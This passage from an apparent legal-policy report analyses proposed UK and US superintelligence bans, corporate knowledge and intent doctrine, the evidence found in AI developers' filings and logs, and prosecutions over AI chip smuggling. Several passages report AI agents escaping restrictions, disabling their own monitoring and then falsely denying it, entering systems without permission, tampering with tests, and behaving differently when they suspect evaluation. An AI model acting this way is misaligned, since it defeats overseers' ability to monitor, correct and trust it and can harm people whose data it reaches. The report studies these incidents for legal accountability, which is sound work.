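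Section 12 would require any company that supplies computing power to tell the Home Secretary if it "knows or suspects" that a customer is using its chips in connection with an offence under the Act. The duty would apply only if the supplier actually knows or suspects this, as is the case for most businesses under Britain's terrorist financing law. The government would publish a list of warning signs. Suppliers that the Home Secretary designates would also have to keep a register of their customers, how much computing power each one uses and the purpose "so far as is known to the provider". A supplier that never asks about the purpose could therefore leave that entry blank.

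Because section 7(2) is so broad, a cloud provider could reasonably suspect almost any frontier developer of improving a listed skill. It would probably report them all, and officials would learn little from the reports. American banks are legally protected from civil suits over their suspicious activity reports, but suppliers have no such protection under section 12.

Section 23 requires the government to set up a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution does not deter developers from disclosing unintended results. Developers would be protected only if they showed that they had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. The coding company that skipped the filter might therefore get no protection, and would have a strong reason to hide the test results that officials most need to see. The scheme might also come too late, because the offences would take effect three months after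 the bill became law, while the government would have six months to write the scheme.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the American bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The second definition resembles the British one. The first is much broader, because a system only has to match human performance. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the test as exceeding human ability, which would cover fewer systems.

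The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify their own functions. Other advanced development would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model.

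All these definitions concern what a system can do. The sponsors' summary specifies no mental state, but the penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans and pauses. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face forced dissolution, the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

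The word "attempts" matters because federal courts normally require proof that a person accused of an attempt intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step towards it. A company that began a training run to build a superintelligence could be guilty even if the run failed, but one that built a superintelligence by accident would not be guilty of an attempt. The British draft covers the failed run without mentioning attempts, because it makes the activities themselves an offence. Its recklessness test could also cover the accident.

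For a completed violation, if a criminal statute doesn't specify a mental state, federal courts usually require knowledge of the facts that make the conduct a crime. Here, the developer would have to know that its system could match people across a broad range of tasks. A developer that built such a system by accident might therefore not be liable until it saw its own test results. Some people argue that a ban on superintelligence needs strict liability, but courts would be reluctant to read that into an offence with a 20-year sentence.

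### The developers' own words

Sponsors of both bills argue that nobody can control a superintelligence. Sobel told Parliament that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". If that is right, a developer's good intentions would not make the system safer, which helps to explain why the British draft does not accept intended benefits as a defence. Some employees of AI developers agree. Cappelletti reports that an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, who was not speaking for his employer, signed statements supporting the American bill.

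Supporters of a ban can also point to developers' own stated goals as a reason to act before superintelligence exists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that many AI companies say they aim to build systems that surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Because these companies have announced their aim, legislatures don't have to guess what they might build, as they normally would with a new industry.

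The announcement supports regulation better than it supports a conviction. A company that promises its investors superintelligence may be exaggerating, and it usually means a machine that will cure diseases, not one that will subvert the police. Under the British draft, however, hoping to cure diseases would be no defence if the company knowingly designed a system that could do both.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September 2026 press release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, relies on different statements. It quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promising to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards. The senator's office accuses all three of failing to back up these promises. It also cites an incident, disclosed in July, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and worked together to break the company's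 restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The promises would be more useful for proving recklessness than intention, because they show that the companies foresaw a danger but show little about what the companies want.

### Vagueness and breadth

In the blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, software engineer Ganglani (2026) argues that a wide definition would outlaw ordinary frontier research, while a narrow one would not apply to anything until it was too late. Ganglani worries most about the precursor ban, because a weak form of self-improvement, such as software that automatically tunes a model's training settings, is already routine.

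Ganglani also thinks no current model meets the bill's main definition. That is doubtful because the summary only requires a system to match people across "a broad range" of tasks, not at every one. Leading models arguably do so already, and almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but it could still ban some that people use every day unless the final text is much tighter.

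American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand. The Supreme Court has recognised that a mental-state requirement can reduce this problem, since it protects people who do not realise what they are doing. Sanders and Casar therefore have a practical reason to add one.

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, and the draft relies on regulations to make its terms more exact. Before prescribing precautions, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament which danger each one addresses and why it goes no further than necessary. The regulations would give developers a much clearer idea of what they had to do. But a minister would decide much of what counts as a crime punishable by life in prison, and the draft sets no deadline for listing the skills. Until the minister listed them, section 7(2) would add nothing to the basic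 offence.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares many of the sponsors' fears, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### A draft treaty that ignores intent

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would avoid most arguments about purpose. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could already download in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would have banned its training. The Hangzhou start-up's crop model, at 4 × 10²², would need approval.

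Compute suits a treaty because rival governments can track chips but cannot see each other's intentions. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check what their owners use them for. Scher and colleagues accept that better algorithms would make models below the limit more capable, so the treaty would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Interviews and whistleblowers would help expose violations. This prohibition depends on the type of research, not the researcher's motive, but it would bring back some of the vagueness because two experts could easily disagree about whether a more efficient training method advances towards superintelligence.

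The treaty and the British draft would often give opposite results. If the London security firm's agent took only 10²¹ operations to train, the treaty's compute limits would not apply to it, but the firm could be guilty under section 7. Training a medical model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations would violate the treaty even if the model had none of the skills on the British list.

### Prospects

Sobel's proposal is a private member's bill, which rarely becomes law without government support, and the government will not back it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day Sobel presented the bill that ministers did not consider a ban the "right approach", though they were exploring narrower measures on risks to national security. In November 2025, a minister had told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that existing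 rules already regulated AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel called for Britain to make the issue part of its G20 presidency in 2027, and counted more than 125 parliamentarians who support binding rules on the most powerful AI. His bill would apply only to work done at least substantially in the UK, so a training run wholly in Texas would remain lawful. This is one reason the bill would require the government to seek an international ban.

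The American bill would require the same of the US government. Cappelletti reports that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

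## Proving what an AI developer intended or knew

If the British bill became law, prosecutors would have to prove what a developer had designed its training run to do, or which risks it had failed to consider. Export officials already have to prove that a supplier knew about a weapons use. Both tasks are harder when the suspect is a company. For example, an engineer at the chemistry company might read the client's requests for lethal compounds but assume that the client studies antidotes. An executive might know that the client works for a foreign army but never see the requests. Neither would recognise a weapons programme, although together they would have enough information to do so.

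### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

US federal courts usually hold a company guilty if one employee, of any rank, committed the whole offence with the required mental state while doing their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved this approach in 1909, ruling that companies may be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents", according to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a University of Chicago Law Review article. Under this approach, if an AI developer's engineer understood what a client was making and kept tuning the model, the company would be treated as knowing it too.

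Under English law, a company's knowledge and intent are traditionally those of the directors and others who act as its "directing mind and will". A 2023 Act added senior managers for economic crimes, and the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act proposed adding them for every offence. Under either the traditional or the expanded test, an engineer's knowledge would rarely be enough to prove that the company knew.

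When information is scattered among employees, American prosecutors have sometimes relied on the collective knowledge doctrine, which treats a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know. The doctrine comes mainly from *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), in which a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The appeals court approved the instruction, calling it necessary for a large company with a "compartmentalized structure".

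Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, point out that the conviction probably did not depend on the doctrine. One head teller had received a memo explaining that the withdrawals were reportable, and once chose not to file because the man was "a good customer", so she had the required mental state on her own.

Later courts have kept the doctrine narrow. A federal court in Pennsylvania wrote in 1990 that employees' knowledge can be added together but specific intent cannot. In 2010 an appeals court refused to let plaintiffs prove fraud against the government by combining "innocent" knowledge from officials who had never spoken to each other. After a gas pipeline explosion in California killed eight people in 2010, prosecutors told a grand jury that it could consider the actions of all the employees of the utility PG&E. The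 judge let the charges stand but instructed the trial jury that PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had, and the jury still convicted the company.

Under these decisions, prosecutors could not prove a weapons purpose by combining the innocent beliefs of the engineer and the executive. They would have a better chance if the charge were breach of a safety duty. According to Nyquist and colleagues, the older cases behind the PG&E ruling involved a regulatory duty to act, a definition of "willful" that included plain indifference, and facts suggesting deliberate disregard. A developer's duty to report incidents could fit that pattern if several teams each saw part of an incident and the company had shown no interest in putting the parts together.

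Critics quoted in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* object that the collective knowledge doctrine punishes negligence as if it were knowledge, because a company that fails to connect what its staff know has only been careless. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis criticises the law for applying the same doctrine to every corporation, although what knowledge means in practice varies with size and industry. That criticism is relevant to frontier developers because they can search and summarise their own records far more easily than a bank could in 1987.

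The US Justice Department has moved away from theories of collective knowledge. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of its Criminal Division, said foreign bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct instead. In December he and the deputy attorney general said prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only when they could also charge an individual. The policy allows exceptions, and a later administration could change it. Courts are reluctant to protect companies that separate staff to keep anyone from learning too much, but an AI laboratory may have a good security reason to restrict who knows about a project.

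### A dishonest employee and an outside warning

Two export settlements show how easily officials can attribute knowledge to a company when it doesn't contest the case. Amplifier Research, a Pennsylvania manufacturer, made 50 unlicensed exports of controlled amplifiers, worth $2.98 million in total, between 2008 and 2011. Its export coordinator, Timothy Gormley, routinely approved shipments once the company had applied for a licence, without waiting for a decision. He typed a false licence number on one invoice and crossed out the correct classification on another. He was the only employee with access to the government's electronic licensing systems, and nobody audited his work.

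BIS's *Order Relating to Amplifier Research Corporation* charged the company with the 50 exports and, separately, with acting with knowledge. BIS argued that the company "knew or had reason to know" the licensing rules because it had obtained five licences for the same class of amplifier during the same period. BIS also relied on Gormley's falsified paperwork.

Gormley certainly knew, but the Export Law Blog questioned whether the company did. The regulations do not specify when a company knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts. The blog argued that a company should count as knowing only if its senior managers ignored a red flag, and that a failure to audit is not a red flag. That would be a fairer rule for companies with a rogue employee. But under the ordinary American approach, Gormley's knowledge counted as the company's because he handled its exports and his shipments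 brought in sales.

The case is a weak precedent because Amplifier Research reported itself and settled without admitting or denying the charges. BIS suspended the entire $500,000 penalty and ordered an outside audit. According to BIS's *Order Denying Export Privileges*, Gormley went to prison for 42 months.

The order mentions no outside warning to Amplifier Research. Unisol International, a camera distributor in Miami, did receive one. After US officials intercepted a customer's shipment of thermal cameras to Ecuador, the customer told Unisol that the cameras needed a licence. Unisol then sold similar cameras for export to Ecuador, Mexico and Venezuela without a licence. BIS treated the warning as knowledge and imposed a $250,000 penalty, $100,000 of it suspended. The export lawyer George Thompson, in *Yet Another U.S. Exporter Penalized for Unlicensed Exports*, asks whether a warning should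 be enough when the charging letter did not establish that anyone had read it. If somebody at Unisol read it and did nothing, the high-probability definition fits well. The warning is much weaker evidence if it went unread, because the company could hardly have disregarded a fact that nobody there had seen.

Misunderstanding the law also does not excuse a company that knows the facts. *Export to Company on Entity List Nets Penalty* describes another case, in which a US firm learned that a Chinese buyer was on a blacklist and that the buyer's name should not appear on shipping documents. The firm went ahead because it considered the buyer its distributor's customer, not its own, and BIS fined it $469,060. A developer that sells access to its models through resellers could easily make the same mistake.

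The content of a tip-off matters most when proving what a frontier developer knew. If an intelligence agency tells the developer that a named account belongs to a weapons laboratory, the developer has knowledge about that customer. An outside researcher's warning that the model will explain how to make a nerve agent gives it knowledge about the model, but not about anyone who plans to make one.

### Plans, computing power, data and rewards

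Research plans are the most direct evidence of intent, because staff usually write them before anything has gone wrong. FLIR Systems, a US thermal imaging company, assured export officials in 2012 and 2013 that it had designed a new sensor specifically for smartphones. It had in fact developed plans to sell the sensor for military use, according to European Sanctions' *BIS announces $300k settlement with FLIR Systems* (2021). A developer whose roadmap set targets for autonomous hacking would similarly struggle to claim that the skill had appeared by accident.

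Published plans can also help to prove intent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October prospectus for its stock market flotation as making "closing the loop" the core business plan. He means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. If the British draft applied to the company's work, prosecutors could cite the prospectus as evidence that Anthropic was pursuing automated AI research. But an amendment of 2 November added that Anthropic had no plans to let Claude design and build new frontier models without substantial human oversight, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. The amendment could be more important than the plan to close the loop, because the draft offence depends on how much autonomy the AI has.

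Spending on computing power shows how serious a developer is, but the total is weak evidence of its purpose. By 10 November, Anthropic had committed to about $901 billion of such spending, most of which could serve any kind of model. How a company divides its computing power internally is better evidence. If managers gave a third of the company's chips to an agent that breaks into networks, they could not call its skill a side effect of general training, though they could still say they wanted it to find weaknesses for clients to fix.

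Training data is often ambiguous evidence of intent. Virology textbooks have an obvious innocent use, but a developer would find it hard to explain why it bought a collection of nerve-agent recipes. A developer that removed dangerous papers from its data must have thought about the danger, so the removal is evidence of both awareness and care.

Reward design is better evidence of what a developer wanted. In reinforcement learning, the developer chooses a score, and training makes the model better at raising it. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues described taking a drug-design model that normally penalised toxicity and changing it to reward toxicity. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX. They were preparing a conference talk about misuse, so although the code would prove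 that they deliberately set the model to look for poisons, it would not prove a weapons purpose.

A reward doesn't prove that the developer wanted everything the model learned from it. A model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to tamper with the tests. If staff saw this happening and kept the same reward, they knew about the tampering, even if they never wanted it.

### Forecasts and securities filings

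Forecasts matter most under rules that cover future events, such as the US export definition of knowledge. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Over nine days in November 2026, four documents bore on whether the company had met that threshold. Three came from Anthropic and one from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

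| Date | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | First amended prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold, but has not judged any current model to be past it |
| 5 November | METR's independent assessment | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
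| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | The company has met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress |

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the system card and the prospectus do not contradict each other, because the system card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns where the company expects its research to go. The prospectus would be good evidence that, by 10 November, Anthropic expected AI to speed up its research dramatically. It would not prove that the company expected any particular harm, since faster research could lead to better medicines, better weapons or both.

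Securities law gives this evidence extra weight. A company that goes public is liable to investors for materially false statements in its prospectus even if it did not intend to deceive them, and the statutory protection for forecasts does not cover an initial public offering. But this liability also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of. Anthropic's October filing warned about weapons development, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, as 虎嗅's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reported. A general warning that something "may" happen should therefore not be treated as proof that the company knew of the danger.

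Descriptions of past events are much stronger evidence. *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了* (梁, 2026) compared the two November versions of Anthropic's prospectus and found that the later one moved misbehaving models to the top of the list of risks and changed "may happen" to "has happened". An error in setting up outside cybersecurity tests had left models connected to the internet, and four of them entered real systems without permission. One used a password it had found to gain administrator rights, then changed settings and read someone's personal information.

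Anthropic could no longer claim to be unaware that its models might do this. But its investigation found no model that had pursued goals beyond its task or tried to evade oversight, so the filing is weak evidence that the company knew of anything worse.

### Test results and system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In its September 2026 *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns existing weapons. The higher threshold concerns novel ones.

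The card would help prove that Anthropic took seriously the possibility that Opus 5.5 could help someone make a known weapon. A developer may treat a model as past a threshold simply because it can't rule out the danger, so that decision is not necessarily an admission that the model can provide such help. The card also doesn't show that Anthropic knew of a particular crime, group or recipient, which is the kind of knowledge that matters under the US material support offences and the law on weapons instruction.

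The card is more useful when the legal standard is what a reasonable developer would have guarded against. It could also be central to a case under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. If the internal results were much worse than the published ones, prosecutors would only have to compare the two documents and find out who had seen both, without having to predict who might misuse the model.

Test results are becoming less reliable as evidence because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer wants. A model that suspects this may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

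A developer that knows models may behave differently when they suspect a test can't rely on a clean result alone to show that it reasonably believed its model was safe. Prosecutors can't use the same result to show that the developer knew the model would misbehave after release. A demonstrated ability is firmer evidence than good behaviour. A model that breaks into a test network has the skill to do so, whether or not it suspected a test, but a model that fails may have been hiding what it can do.

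### Staff warnings and incident logs

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026). Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. Axios also reported that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these internal models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

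A court would give little weight to a news report about unnamed employees. It could consider their original messages, because US evidence rules generally let the other side use an employee's statements about their work against the employer. An employee who wrote "this model frightens me" had thought about a risk. If a message described how the model got out of its test environment, everyone who read it knew that this had happened.

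Disagreement among staff makes it harder to prove that managers knew a disaster was highly probable, but it is easier to prove that they had notice of the risk. Notice could be enough under the British draft, which tells courts to consider whether a developer ignored warnings. A written record showing that managers investigated and answered the warnings would be some of the best evidence for the defence.

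Incident logs help to establish when a company learned something. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Internal records could show when OpenAI discovered the breach, and so whether it had delayed telling anyone or had not noticed. The date of discovery would also matter if another agent later did the same thing, because from that date the company knew its agents were capable of it.

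Logs are poor evidence of intent, because most entries record something the developer did not want. They may not show that the developer understood what happened either. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation. A developer in that position may know that something similar will probably happen again but not which task will trigger it.

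### When an AI agent makes the discovery

AI agents carry out a growing share of the leading developers' research and record their reasoning as they work. Suppose an agent tests a new model overnight, notes that the model can probably design a working nerve agent, and moves on to the next experiment, but nobody reads the note for three weeks.

Under current American law, the note alone would probably not count as the company's knowledge. The law attributes human agents' knowledge to their company, but the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) likewise argues that an AI agent cannot have criminal intent, because the law does not recognise it as a person with a mind. The note is closer to Unisol's letter, if nobody had opened that letter. It might satisfy an objective test, such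 as the US Treasury's rule on what a diligent inquiry would have uncovered, but not a test that requires awareness.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a simpler version of the problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. The program could only follow its programmer's instructions, so the court examined what he had in mind when he wrote it to decide whether the seller had known of the buyers' mistake. That approach would be hard to apply to a research agent that chooses its own experiments.

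*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests using an AI system's behaviour as evidence of human fault without treating the system as a person. The goals the system pursued would serve as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for care. The proposal works best for negligence, because the overnight note shows what the developer could have learned by reading its own records. It is less convincing for intent, because developers often fail to give a model the goals they want. The logs may also be wrong. For example, one of the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring later falsely denied doing so.

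Krook would make developers strictly liable for some public harms, so nobody would have to decide what the agent's notes proved. A narrower rule would require developers to send certain findings to a named person within a day, and would treat that person as having read them.

### Who can obtain the evidence

Most of these documents are private. AI companies have supplied most of what the public knows about the risks, as AP (2026) noted when METR published its findings on Anthropic.

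Government agencies can compel AI developers to disclose information. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It does not have to prove an intent to deceive. It cannot bring criminal charges, but it can share evidence with other law-enforcement agencies that agree to keep it confidential. Texas's attorney general can demand similar records after a single complaint.

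Outside evaluators see more of a developer's daily work, but only with its consent. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment, saying that publication could help other developers move faster. Readers must therefore take much of METR's conclusion on trust. OpenAI has similar agreements with METR and three other organisations, and can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

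These terms control what evaluators publish, but they would not normally stop a court from ordering a company to produce the original documents. An evaluator's criticism can also serve as a warning, like the one Unisol received. METR said in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much its research was accelerating. If Anthropic repeated the August claims now, it could not say that nobody had questioned them.

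State laws also require regular reports. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours from 1 January 2027. In California, an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether OpenAI's monitoring cases would qualify. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors usually check whether a company followed its procedures, so they are more likely to notice that it skipped a test than that it hid its purpose.

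Whistleblowers can explain what a document meant to the people who wrote it. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Other staff mostly depend on general whistleblower laws, which protect reports of illegal conduct better than reports of dangerous but lawful conduct. Anthropic publishes a policy against retaliation for reporting breaches of its safety framework.

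SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. This could solve part of the problem in the chemistry example, because if the engineer reported the client's requests, the developer would have to share that report with the executive within three months.

### What lawyers can keep confidential

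Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege covers what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts, so emailing an existing test result to a lawyer does not make it privileged.

It is harder to say whether privilege covers a test that lawyers commission. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that an internal investigation can be privileged if obtaining legal advice was one of its significant purposes, even if company policy or regulations required it. But in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, although its lawyers had supervised the work, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons. A frontier developer needs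 routine safety tests to decide whether to release a model, so it would struggle to protect them from disclosure. It has a better claim to privilege for a lawyer's memo on whether the results trigger a reporting duty.

Privilege also does not apply if the company used the lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud. Individuals can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, but companies have no such right under the US Constitution. So an engineer could decline to testify about the nerve agents, but the company would still have to produce the engineer's messages to colleagues.

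## How knowledge and intent rules are avoided, and how the law responds

Employees' messages have been central to recent prosecutions in the AI chip trade. Prosecutors must prove that a violation was wilful, and in three of the best-documented cases they have relied on evidence that people concealed who would receive the goods, because someone who hides a fact usually knows it.

### Three cases from the chip trade

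Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 the US government put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because officials believed its supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer warned staff the same day that sales to the university would need a licence. Employees in China kept selling to it under an alias, Central South CAD Center.

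The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* quotes Cadence's head of sales in China, who told colleagues in May 2015 to use only the alias in English because the subject was "too sensitive". In 2019 an employee had a weekly email recalled and reissued without its reference to the Chinese army. Cadence staff had also installed equipment on the university's campus.

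In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and admitted at least 59 illegal exports. BIS (2025) valued the sales through the alias at $45.3 million. The criminal and civil penalties came to more than $140 million, about three times the value of those sales. The plea agreement still needed a judge's approval when the department announced it.

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports in the "Operation Gatekeeper" prosecutions, which became public that December. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using papers that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. More than $50 million in wire transfers had come from China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu faced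 up to 10 years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for February 2026.

The Wire China reported that two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors allege that Gong's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts. CyberScoop reports that an undercover agent watched the relabelling, and that one worker told investigators about instructions Gong gave in an encrypted group chat. Yuan allegedly agreed to have inspectors not mention that the goods were going to China, and discussed giving US officials a false story about the customer.

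The Justice Department's chip smuggling case was at risk of dismissal in June 2026. President Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell some chips to vetted Chinese customers, and the judge ordered prosecutors to hand over private White House communications about the change. The judge had indicated that a refusal would justify dismissing the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported that the judge then withdrew the order but postponed the trial.

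In the largest case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that false papers named it as the end user. Servers worth about $510 million allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The defendants then allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas for inspectors to count. According to the allegations, a surveillance camera recorded Sun preparing some of the replicas, using a hair dryer to move the serial-number stickers.

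Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, and Chang has not appeared in court. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists Liaw's next court date as 3 May 2027 and Sun's sentencing as 8 September 2027. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors charged another man, Shuwei Shao, and alleged that some of the diversion was on behalf of the company Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026).

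These cases depend on who received the goods and where, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone knew of a military use. The alleged concealment also left plenty of evidence. A supplier who doesn't lie but avoids asking questions is much harder to convict.

### Assurances that nobody checks

A buyer can keep a supplier from having knowledge by lying to it, and one legal response is to punish the liar. In November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted the Chinese technology company Huawei of deceiving banks about its business in Iran, among other crimes (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). Huawei says it will appeal. But such prosecutions come years after the lie, and many buyers stay abroad, where American courts can't reach them.

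The supplier can rely on an assurance only until a red flag appears. In a Tampa case that EconoTimes describes, prosecutors allege that the stated buyer of AI chips was Janford Realtor, a firm that had never completed a property deal. A quick search would have given any seller reason to question why an estate agent was buying the chips. BIS guidance from May 2025 encourages exporters to consider asking chip customers for more information and assurances. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that a customer's refusal to provide them may be a red flag.

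Inspections test an assurance better than paperwork does, but they can fail if inspectors are shown fake goods or if the person approving the sale is part of the scheme. In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's site, but prosecutors allege that the team was looking at replicas. Prosecutors in Taiwan say that selling more than eight high-end servers there required staff to visit the customer. They allege that 74 servers still reached China, and in August 2026 they charged nine people, including the Nvidia manager who authorised the chips' release, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

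Unlike a chip supplier, an AI developer that runs its model on its own computers can compare what a customer promised with what the customer asks the model to do. The chemistry company's client might claim to study antidotes, but its requests for compounds ranked by lethality would contradict that. The developer loses this check if it sells the client a copy of the weights.

Governments can also require a licence regardless of what the supplier knows. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department said on 16 November 2026 that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. This makes a false claim about the final customer less useful, because an official reviews the sale before the chips leave. Honest buyers in those five countries also have to wait for licences.

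### Dividing knowledge among people and companies

Cadence's sales staff in China hid the university's identity from the company's compliance officers. The company was still liable because, under the ordinary American rule, the sales staff's knowledge counted as the company's.

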